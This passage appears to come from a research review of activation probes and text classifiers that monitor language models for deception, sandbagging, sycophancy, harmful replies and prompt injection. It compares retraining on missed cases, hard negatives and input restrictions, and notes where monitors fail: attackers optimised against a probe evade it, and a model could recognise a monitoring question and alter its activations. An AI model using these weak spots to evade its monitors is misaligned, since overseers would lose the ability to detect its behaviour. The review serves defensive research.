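Training on missed cases from ten rounds of blind search raised AUROC by about 0.01 for two concepts and 0.04 for the third. The high-stakes probe reached 0.887 after one round, then lost most of that gain. Informed searches helped much more on two of the concepts, so knowing what the new data looked like mattered more than finding the probe's mistakes.

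Training on ordinary examples worked better than training on searched ones for high-stakes situations, about as well for harmful replies, and worse for instruction following. The comparison is rough because the training sets differed in size, but a developer who doesn't know what the new data will look like may gain as much from asking for more varied examples as from searching for cases the probe misses.

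Under the normal model, the high-stakes AUROCs correspond roughly to a recall at 1% FPR of 19% before the search, 21% after the blind search and 31% after the informed search.

Training on mistakes pooled from several attackers sometimes made probes worse. For high-stakes situations, Checkervarty pooled the starting examples and blind-search mistakes from three attackers. The resulting probes had an AUROC 0.12 lower than probes trained on the starting examples alone. The mistakes may have been too unlike ordinary high-stakes conversations, or the judge may have mislabelled some of them. For instruction following, similar pooling helped slightly.

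Each round was also a new search for mistakes, because the attackers faced the newly trained probe. Rounds typically yielded 10 to 60 usable mistakes, so retraining didn't stop the attackers from finding more. That range alone doesn't show whether mistakes became harder to find.

### When one kind of example covers another

Whether retraining helps on a new kind of miss depends partly on the concept. In a separate experiment, Checkervarty grouped real examples by source dataset and treated each dataset as one kind. Checkervarty trained one probe on a single kind and tested it on the others. Another probe was trained on every kind except the one it was tested on, to measure how much of the usual gain from training remained.

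| Concept | Kinds | AUROC on other kinds after training on one | Gain that remains without the tested kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-stakes situation | 4 | 0.87 | 95% |
| Harmful reply | 4 | 0.75 | 76% |
| Instruction followed | 6 | 0.59 | 51% |

For detecting high-stakes situations, training examples from chatbot conversations, medical records and tool calls are largely interchangeable, but examples of different kinds of instruction-following failure mostly are not. A probe trained on needless refusals performed near chance on every other kind of failure, such as answering an earlier question again. Training on the other five kinds, however, gave 85% of the usual gain on refusals.

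A probe needs few examples of the right kind. With real examples from the tested kind alone, the median probe reached half of its eventual gain after 9 to 17 examples, depending on the concept. With a mixture of all kinds, it needed more. Let R be the number of mixed examples that do the work of one example of the tested kind. Checkervarty estimates it from K, the number of kinds, and T, the AUROC on other kinds after training on one:

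R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

If T = 1, the kinds are interchangeable and R = 1. If T = 0.5 (chance), only examples of the tested kind help, and R = K. For instruction following, K = 6 and T = 0.59 give R ≈ 5.1, and the measured median was 4.7. For high-stakes situations, K = 4 and T = 0.87 give R ≈ 1.8, compared with a measured 1.5. The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value on 12 of the 14 real datasets.

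A developer could run the same check on missed cases. They would sort the confirmed misses by kind, such as bland administrative requests or serious matters buried in small talk, then train on one kind at a time and test on the others. If T is near 0.5, retraining on known misses will probably do little to help the probe catch unknown ones. The earlier check used ordinary examples, and misses may transfer less well because a probe tends to miss the cases that differ most from everything else.

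### A few labelled examples from the new data

If the developer can label some of the new data, no search is necessary. McKenzie and colleagues trained high-stakes probes on synthetic conversations, then for 20 more passes on examples from the target datasets, half of them high-stakes. As few as 32 examples raised the mean AUROC, and with more examples the probes outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest monitor in the comparison. Even with 256 target examples, probes trained on both synthetic and target data beat those trained on target data alone.

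These examples were chosen at random, not because the probe had missed them, and the test data came from the same datasets, so the result shows that a probe can adapt quickly to data somebody has labelled. Two of the six test datasets had no examples available for training, so testing on them could have shown whether the gain extends to data nobody labelled. However, McKenzie and colleagues leave both out of the average they report for these retrained probes.

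A developer may have only a handful of real misses. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this situation by training spam probes on 1 to 10 real spam emails. They used GPT-4o-mini to write more spam based on those emails. For the five best types of probe, doubling the positives this way raised recall at 1% FPR by about 10 points, roughly as much as doubling the real ones. Expanding the positives 10 or 20 times produced worse probes than expanding them less. Some of the generated emails were very similar to one another, and the probes seemed to learn the generator's style.

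Adding negatives had mixed effects. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared balanced training sets with sets that had 1,750 harmless emails for the same few spam emails, and then tested the probes on spam text messages as well. These are the changes in recall at 1% FPR from using the larger number of negatives:

| Spam emails in training | Spam emails in the test | Spam text messages in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
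| 1 to 10 | +9.3 points | −3.1 points |
| 50 to 150 | +1.5 points | −5.9 points |

All the extra negatives were emails from one collection, so the probe got no extra training on harmless text messages. In the first row, AUROC on text messages rose by 0.012 even though recall fell. The small AUROC gains in Checkervarty's blind searches could also have come with lower recall at a low FPR.

### Indirect evidence from text classifiers

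Researchers have more often retrained classifiers that take text as input, which gives only indirect evidence about probes. Retraining such a classifier changes the whole network, so it can learn new features, whereas retraining a linear probe only changes how it weights the activations it receives.

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early example, a Redwood Research classifier that filtered out story continuations in which somebody gets injured. Contractors searched for injuries that the classifier missed, and the team retrained it on those misses. After retraining, the time contractors needed to find a new miss by hand rose from 20 minutes to 44 on average. With a tool that helped them edit the text, it rose from 13 minutes to 26. The classifier's performance on ordinary text didn't get worse.

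If all attempts take equally long and each succeeds with probability q, the average time to find a miss is proportional to 1/q, so if the time doubles, attempts are succeeding half as often. This is a real improvement in a fresh search, but a person could still find a miss in under an hour using the same kinds of attack that supplied the training data. More generally, attackers or models optimised against a particular probe can still evade it.

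Chen and colleagues used language models instead of contractors to attack a detector of malicious prompts. In the most aggressive version of their search, GPT-4o wrote new attacks based only on attacks that the detector had missed, and another model paraphrased them. The detector's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 37.0% after one round and to 31.8% after ten. Chen and colleagues describe this as a loss of detection, but they also report that half of the test prompts were harmless, so false alarms may explain part of the drop.

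They retrained the detector after five rounds and tested it on prompts set aside before the search. The original detector's accuracy on these was 82.1%. The table compares four ways of generating attacks:

| Source of the new attacks | Original detector on the generated data | Retrained detector on the held-out prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known attacks | 95.6% | 81.1% |
| Known attacks, paraphrased | 65.9% | 93.9% |
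| Missed attacks | 56.9% | 93.6% |
| Missed attacks, paraphrased | 32.9% | 93.2% |

Retraining raised accuracy on the held-out prompts by about 11 to 12 points in three of the four cases. But the attacks that fooled the detector most often were no better as training data than simple paraphrases of known attacks. Even the plain version in the first row reached 92.8% after ten rounds.

Chen and colleagues suggest that training on harder attacks makes detectors more robust in ways that their held-out set is too easy to show. That is possible, but they never tested the retrained detectors on the evasive prompts or against a new search, so we don't know how much of the fall to 37% retraining would have reversed.

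### Fewer misses or fewer false alarms?

Most of the gain on the held-out prompts came from fewer false alarms. Chen and colleagues break down the results for one detector retrained with a mixture of known and missed attacks. They also tested it on the same prompts with altered wording, punctuation and format.

| | Original prompts: before | Original prompts: after | Altered prompts: before | Altered prompts: after |
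| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 29.6% | 9.7% | 72.4% | 9.7% |
| Disguised text caught | 92.8% | 99.0% | 94.8% | 90.7% |
| Attempts to redirect the model caught | 95.3% | 96.6% | 97.3% | 91.3% |
| Role-play attacks caught | 97.6% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 88.2% |
| Other attacks caught | 94.5% | 95.3% | 92.1% | 81.9% |

The paper reports that recall on altered attacks fell by 4 to 10 percentage points, while the false positive rate fell by 63 points. The exact values are doubtful, because the paper gives the same breakdown for a second detector whose overall accuracy differs by almost a point.

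It would be wrong to conclude that retraining made the detector worse at recognising these attacks. Under the normal model, the distance between the mean scores of attacks and harmless prompts, in standard deviations, is

d = Φ⁻¹(recall) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

For altered role-play attacks, this distance rose from 2.14 − 0.59 = 1.55 to 1.19 + 1.30 = 2.49. At a threshold with 9.7% FPR, the original detector would have caught Φ(1.55 − 1.30) ≈ 60% of these attacks, compared with 88% after retraining. The 60% is a rough estimate, but the difference suggests retraining made the detector better at telling these attacks from harmless prompts.

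### Harmless twins

Retraining on misses also raises the scores of harmless texts in the same style unless the training set includes matched negatives. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* tests how much such negatives help outside the training data. Its probes detect prompt injections, instructions that an attacker plants in content an agent reads, such as an email or web page.

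For each attack in one common format, the experimenters added two kinds of negative example to the training data. A clean twin is the same point in the same task without the injection, and a look-alike puts a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They also added some attacks without the formatting, so that the probe couldn't treat the formatting as proof of an attack. The figures below are medians over six models for the same type of linear classifier, trained with and without these additions. "New applications" means that they trained the probe on two simulated products, such as banking and Slack, and tested it on two others.

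| | Familiar: standard data | Familiar: matched data | New: standard data | New: matched data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean twins flagged | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes flagged | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to people flagged | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Attacks without special formatting caught | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

In familiar applications, the probe lost almost no recall on unformatted attacks. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the probe missed 42% of these attacks instead of 11%. Scores were lower overall there, so part of this loss comes from threshold drift.

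The choice of threshold can reverse the result. With a threshold that flags 1% of normal traffic in the training applications, the probe trained on matched data caught 82% of the attacks that had succeeded against the agent in new applications, compared with 69% for the same classifier trained on standard data. But when the threshold was set to flag 1% of the new application's own traffic, the probe trained on matched data caught 74%, while an earlier type of probe, trained on standard data with a different recipe, caught 87%.

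Each kind of negative example mainly reduced false alarms on examples of the same kind. In familiar applications, adding only clean twins to the training data cut the false-alarm rate on twins from 57% to 22%, but on look-alikes only from 96% to 89%. Adding only look-alikes cut the rate to 12% on look-alikes and 37% on twins. With both added, the probe still flagged 49% of harmless notices in two other attack formats, for which the training data included no look-alikes.

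Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found the same limit more starkly in text classifiers, so this is again indirect evidence. They added 419 hard negatives to the training data of two prompt-injection detectors. The new examples were harmless prompts about security, written for the purpose. They then measured false alarms on other prompts written in a similar way and on harmless prompts about security and AI from public collections, many of them real chats:

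| Detector | Purpose-written: before | Purpose-written: after | Public collections: before | Public collections: after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 48.1% | 0.1% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% | 1.2% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The smaller detector's improvement on the public prompts could be due to chance, since it varied a lot among five training runs. Using 100, 200 or 300 of the hard negatives instead of all 419 made no consistent difference on those prompts. Before the additions, one run of the DeBERTa detector gave about a third of all the harmless test prompts a score of at least 0.9, so the false alarms weren't borderline cases that a higher threshold would remove.

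Harmless prompts that gave the model a role or a command set off false alarms more than twice as often as others from the public collections (59% compared with 25% for DeBERTa). But the source of a prompt still mattered after Shire and Kim accounted for this structure, so writing more examples with it might not be enough. They didn't test hard negatives from the public collections. A developer who already uses a monitor has something similar, because reviewers who check its flags label real false alarms.

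## What else raises recall on new distributions?

Retraining on missed cases changes the weights a linear probe applies to an activation. A developer can instead change the probe's input. Four recent papers each test a way to do this, but three report only AUROC, so there is little direct evidence about recall at a low false positive rate (FPR).

The aim is to give the probe less opportunity to use surface cues. In the earlier example with one entry for harm and one for phrasing, the probe scored harmful commands below harmless questions because the phrasing signal was k = 2 times as strong. Either of two changes would fix this without any harmful commands in the training data:

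- Remove the phrasing entry, so that the score depends only on harm.
- Make the harm signal four times as strong, so that k falls to 0.5. Phrasing then contributes k² = 0.25 times as much as harm. Relative to harm's contribution of 1, a harmful command scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and a harmless question scores −0.75.

In real activations, nobody knows in advance which directions carry harm and which carry phrasing. Suppose a developer keeps m directions, the columns of a matrix U, and trains the probe on the m numbers Uᵀx. With weights v, the score is

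v·(Uᵀx) + b = (Uv)·x + b

This is still a linear probe on x, but its weight vector Uv must be a combination of the m chosen directions. Features orthogonal to all of them can't affect the score, so the constraint can exclude signs of harm as well as surface cues.

### Asking the model a question first

Prompted probing strengthens the signal instead of removing directions. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) followed each passage with a question, such as whether it contained violence, and told the model to answer yes or no. They then trained a logistic regression probe on the last activation before the answer. To answer, the model has to gather relevant evidence from the passage, so the concept should be more prominent in that activation. Unlike retraining or projection, prompting also makes the model do new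 computation, which could bring out information that the original activations didn't encode linearly.

Tillman and Mossing used a version of GPT-4o and 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment and violence. Prompted probes beat ordinary last-token probes, most clearly when there were few training examples. To test new distributions, they trained on English and tested on other languages, and also tested a shift between single messages and multi-turn chats. (The paper contradicts itself about which of these two the probes were trained on.)

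In all four comparisons (two concepts, each under two shifts), prompted probes did at least as well on the new data as ordinary probes with the same AUROC on familiar data. The advantage was clearer for other languages than for chats. However, the results are all AUROCs, and the test set is too small to measure recall at 1% FPR precisely. It has 373 passages without harassment, so the threshold would depend on about four of them.

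Tillman and Mossing compared this with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation from a small subset of its learned features. Theirs had about 512,000 features, with an average of 64 active per token. For each passage, they took each feature's highest value across all tokens. They then gave the probe the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between positives and negatives in the training set.

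With plenty of training data, these probes were about as good as prompted ones on familiar passages, but they transferred worse than ordinary probes in two of the four comparisons. This may be because choosing features by how well they separate the training classes also selects surface cues. Combining the autoencoder with the question improved little on the better of the two methods.

The text that David and colleagues appended to each message works in a similar way. It raised recall at a 1% false positive rate on datasets left out of training, but the probe still missed more than half of the attacks.

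Prompted probing also takes more compute than an ordinary probe. Tillman and Mossing put the conversation into a new prompt, so the model must process it all again. Several monitors can share most of that processing if the question comes only after the conversation, and this performed almost as well as also introducing the task beforehand. David and colleagues' approach adds only about 30 tokens.

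A model trying to hide its behaviour could also recognise the question and change its activations in response. A probe that reads only the original activations gives the model no question to recognise.

### Directions from honest and deceptive characters

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, looked for directions that distinguish honest from deceptive characters. Their idea is that a language model produces text by simulating some kind of character. If deceptive answers on different topics come from similar characters, the directions that separate characters should transfer better than those learned from one dataset. For deception, the method works as follows:

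1. Instruct Llama 3.2-3B to play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. Include the default assistant for reference.
2. Ask each character the same ten questions about disclosing awkward facts, using two versions of its instructions. Average the activations over the answers to get one vector per character.
3. Subtract the overall mean and find the principal components of these vectors. The first component is the direction along which the characters differ most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it.
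4. Project labelled training examples onto the first three components and train a logistic regression probe on the resulting three numbers.

The first component cleanly separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones, and the same method worked for sycophancy. Mahadik and Skapars then trained and tested probes on five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets. Persona coordinates raised AUROC for most pairs of different training and test datasets, especially where ordinary probes transferred poorly, but lowered it in some cases where the training and test data came from the same dataset.

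The deception results, which show the gain from the first component alone, follow this pattern because a probe on one component has a single weight. Training can change only the sign of its ranking, so its AUROC on a given test set is the same whatever data it was trained on, unless that data gives it the wrong sign. This keeps the probe from learning a dataset's surface cues, but also from learning anything useful that the component leaves out.

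Mahadik and Skapars also combined the deceptive and sycophantic characters, which improved many transfers between the two behaviours. They don't report recall, and most of their test sets are too small to measure it at a low FPR. The sycophancy sets have 22 to 40 examples each, half of them negatives, so one false alarm gives an FPR of 5% to 9%. The characters also act on instructions, and probes that detect instructed lies often miss lies that a model learned in training.

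### Choosing components for deception

A developer can also choose directions from the training data itself. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-playing scenarios from the collection that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, using activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. They computed the first 100 principal components of the training activations and looked for a subset that would transfer to the insider trading and sandbagging scenarios.

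A search started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset. The probe's weights still came only from the role-playing data. The search kept 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the dataset. It gives an upper limit on what selecting components can achieve, but it isn't a usable method because a developer with those labels could simply train on them.

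Their practical method needs no examples from the new dataset. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. It described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Its instructions were to give low ratings to surface cues. No component scored above 6, and Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 in both of two runs. One of these contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details. These are the AUROCs on the two harder datasets:

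| Probe | Reporting insider trading | Sandbagging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role-playing data, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-playing data, 19 components chosen by GPT-5-mini | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-playing data, components chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Under the normal model, the 19 components would raise recall at 1% FPR from about 6% to 26% on insider trading, but only from 3% to 4% on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars didn't measure recall. They tested only one model and one training dataset, which had 231 examples after they removed ambiguous ones.

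Using fewer components wasn't enough by itself. The 19 components with the most variance did much worse than the chosen 19 on both datasets. The components with the largest weights in the original probe transferred about as badly as the full activations. Even choosing the components that best separated the new dataset's classes gave an AUROC below 0.5 on sandbagging. A component can separate the classes in both datasets but in opposite directions, so weights learned on one would be wrong for the other.

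Keeping only components with high variance is especially risky for rare positives. If a feature has size s in a share p of texts and is absent from the rest, its variance is

p(1 − p)s²

A feature of size 3 that appears in 1% of texts has a variance of about 0.09, while a phrasing cue that is +1 in half of the texts and −1 in the other half has a variance of 1. A cut-off based on variance would keep the cue and drop the rare feature, even though the rare feature is three times as large in the texts that have it.

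### Similarity to a fixed set of examples

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, described each activation by its angles to those of 300 or 600 training examples, called anchors. They first joined the activations from all layers into one long vector g(x). For anchor aᵢ, the probe receives

rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) )

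For Llama-3.1-8B, this reduces 131,072 numbers to 300 or 600. Different models can use the same anchor texts, so a probe trained on one model can run on another, which was the method's main purpose.

Anchors also restrict which directions the probe can use. For angles near 90°, arccos(c) is close to π/2 − c, so a weighted sum of the angles is nearly a linear score whose weight vector is a combination of the anchors' activations. But Bakker and Louizos drew the anchors at random from the training data, so these directions may have little to do with the concept.

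The following results compare anchored probes with ordinary linear probes on the same model. In the maths tests, the probe uses the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether the final answer will be correct. In the safety tests, it predicts whether another model, Llama Guard, will label an answer unsafe.

| Training data → test data | AUROC: ordinary | AUROC: anchored | Recall at 10% FPR: ordinary | Recall at 10% FPR: anchored |
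| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH → MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 40.7% | 49.1% |
| MATH → GSM8K | 0.630 | 0.753 | 18.3% | 36.6% |
| BeaverTails → BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| Toxic-chat → Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 68.6% | 65.9% |
| BeaverTails → Toxic-chat | 0.727 | 0.702 | – | – |
| Toxic-chat → BeaverTails | 0.839 | 0.855 | – | – |

Recall doubled on GSM8K, a different set of maths problems. However, a positive here is a correct solution, and a monitor would normally need to catch the wrong ones. Recall was also measured at a lenient FPR of 10%. The normal model predicts recall of 21% and 38% at that rate, close to the measured values, but only about 3% and 9% at 1% FPR.

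Anchors did not improve average transfer between the two safety datasets (AUROC 0.779, compared with 0.783 for ordinary probes). They helped transfer in one direction but hurt it in the other. Toxic-chat examples were slightly farther from the BeaverTails anchors than BeaverTails examples were from the toxic-chat anchors, so poor coverage may be part of the problem.

Bakker and Louizos therefore tried taking half of the anchors from each dataset, without using labels from the new one, but they also changed the model at the same time. In the harder direction, from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat, recall at 10% FPR rose from 24.9% to 35.5%, while AUROC stayed at about 0.70. Averaged over both directions, AUROC fell from 0.750 to 0.704. A developer who looked only at AUROC would have rejected the change, even though it caught more unsafe answers in the harder direction.

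Anchored probes also lost less performance under some other changes. When Bakker and Louizos removed the instructions from multiple-choice prompts, recall at 10% FPR for predicting the right answer fell by 23.7 points with ordinary probes and by about 14 with anchored ones. After the monitored model was fine-tuned, ordinary safety probes lost 5 to 10 points of AUROC on average, while anchored probes lost at most about 4. AUROC doesn't measure whether the old threshold still gave the intended FPR.

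### How these methods compare with retraining

All of these methods still need an ordinary labelled training set. Their other requirements differ from those of retraining:

| Method | Additional data | Additional work for each text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining on missed cases | Confirmed misses and harmless texts in the same style | None |
| Prompted probing | A question about the concept | The model processes the question, and sometimes the whole text again |
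| Persona coordinates | Answers from the model in character, about 320 for deception | A projection onto a few directions |
| Subspace selection | Descriptions and ratings of 100 components by a language model | A projection onto 19 directions |
| Anchors | Activations for 300 to 600 texts, which need no labels | Angles to every anchor, using activations from all layers |

The alternatives don't require finding missed cases first, so a developer can use them before knowing where the probe is weak. Retraining is better suited to fixing a known weakness, because it trains the probe on the cases it missed.

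None of the four papers retrains a probe on missed cases or compares its method with such retraining. David and colleagues come closest in their work on typos, where reading activations after the appended text gave higher recall on misspelled prompts than adding typos to the training prompts did. But those typos were random, not chosen because the probe had missed them, and a typo is a much smaller change than a new kind of request.

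Restricting a probe to a few directions before retraining it could reduce memorisation. A probe with three inputs and a constant can fit arbitrary labels on at most four examples, so it could learn from 20 misses only if they had something in common. But if the chosen directions exclude what the misses have in common, training on more misses won't help.

It therefore matters whether a developer adds the misses before or after computing the components. In the variance example, a feature present in 1% of texts had a variance of 0.09. If the developer first adds enough misses to raise that share to 20%, the feature's variance rises to 1.44, more than that of the phrasing cue. With anchors, a developer could similarly include some of the misses among the anchor texts.

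A developer can check whether a restriction has removed the signal by training two probes on the misses and harmless texts, one with the full activations and one with the restricted inputs. If the restricted probe catches far fewer held-out misses at the same FPR, the restriction has probably discarded information that retraining would need.
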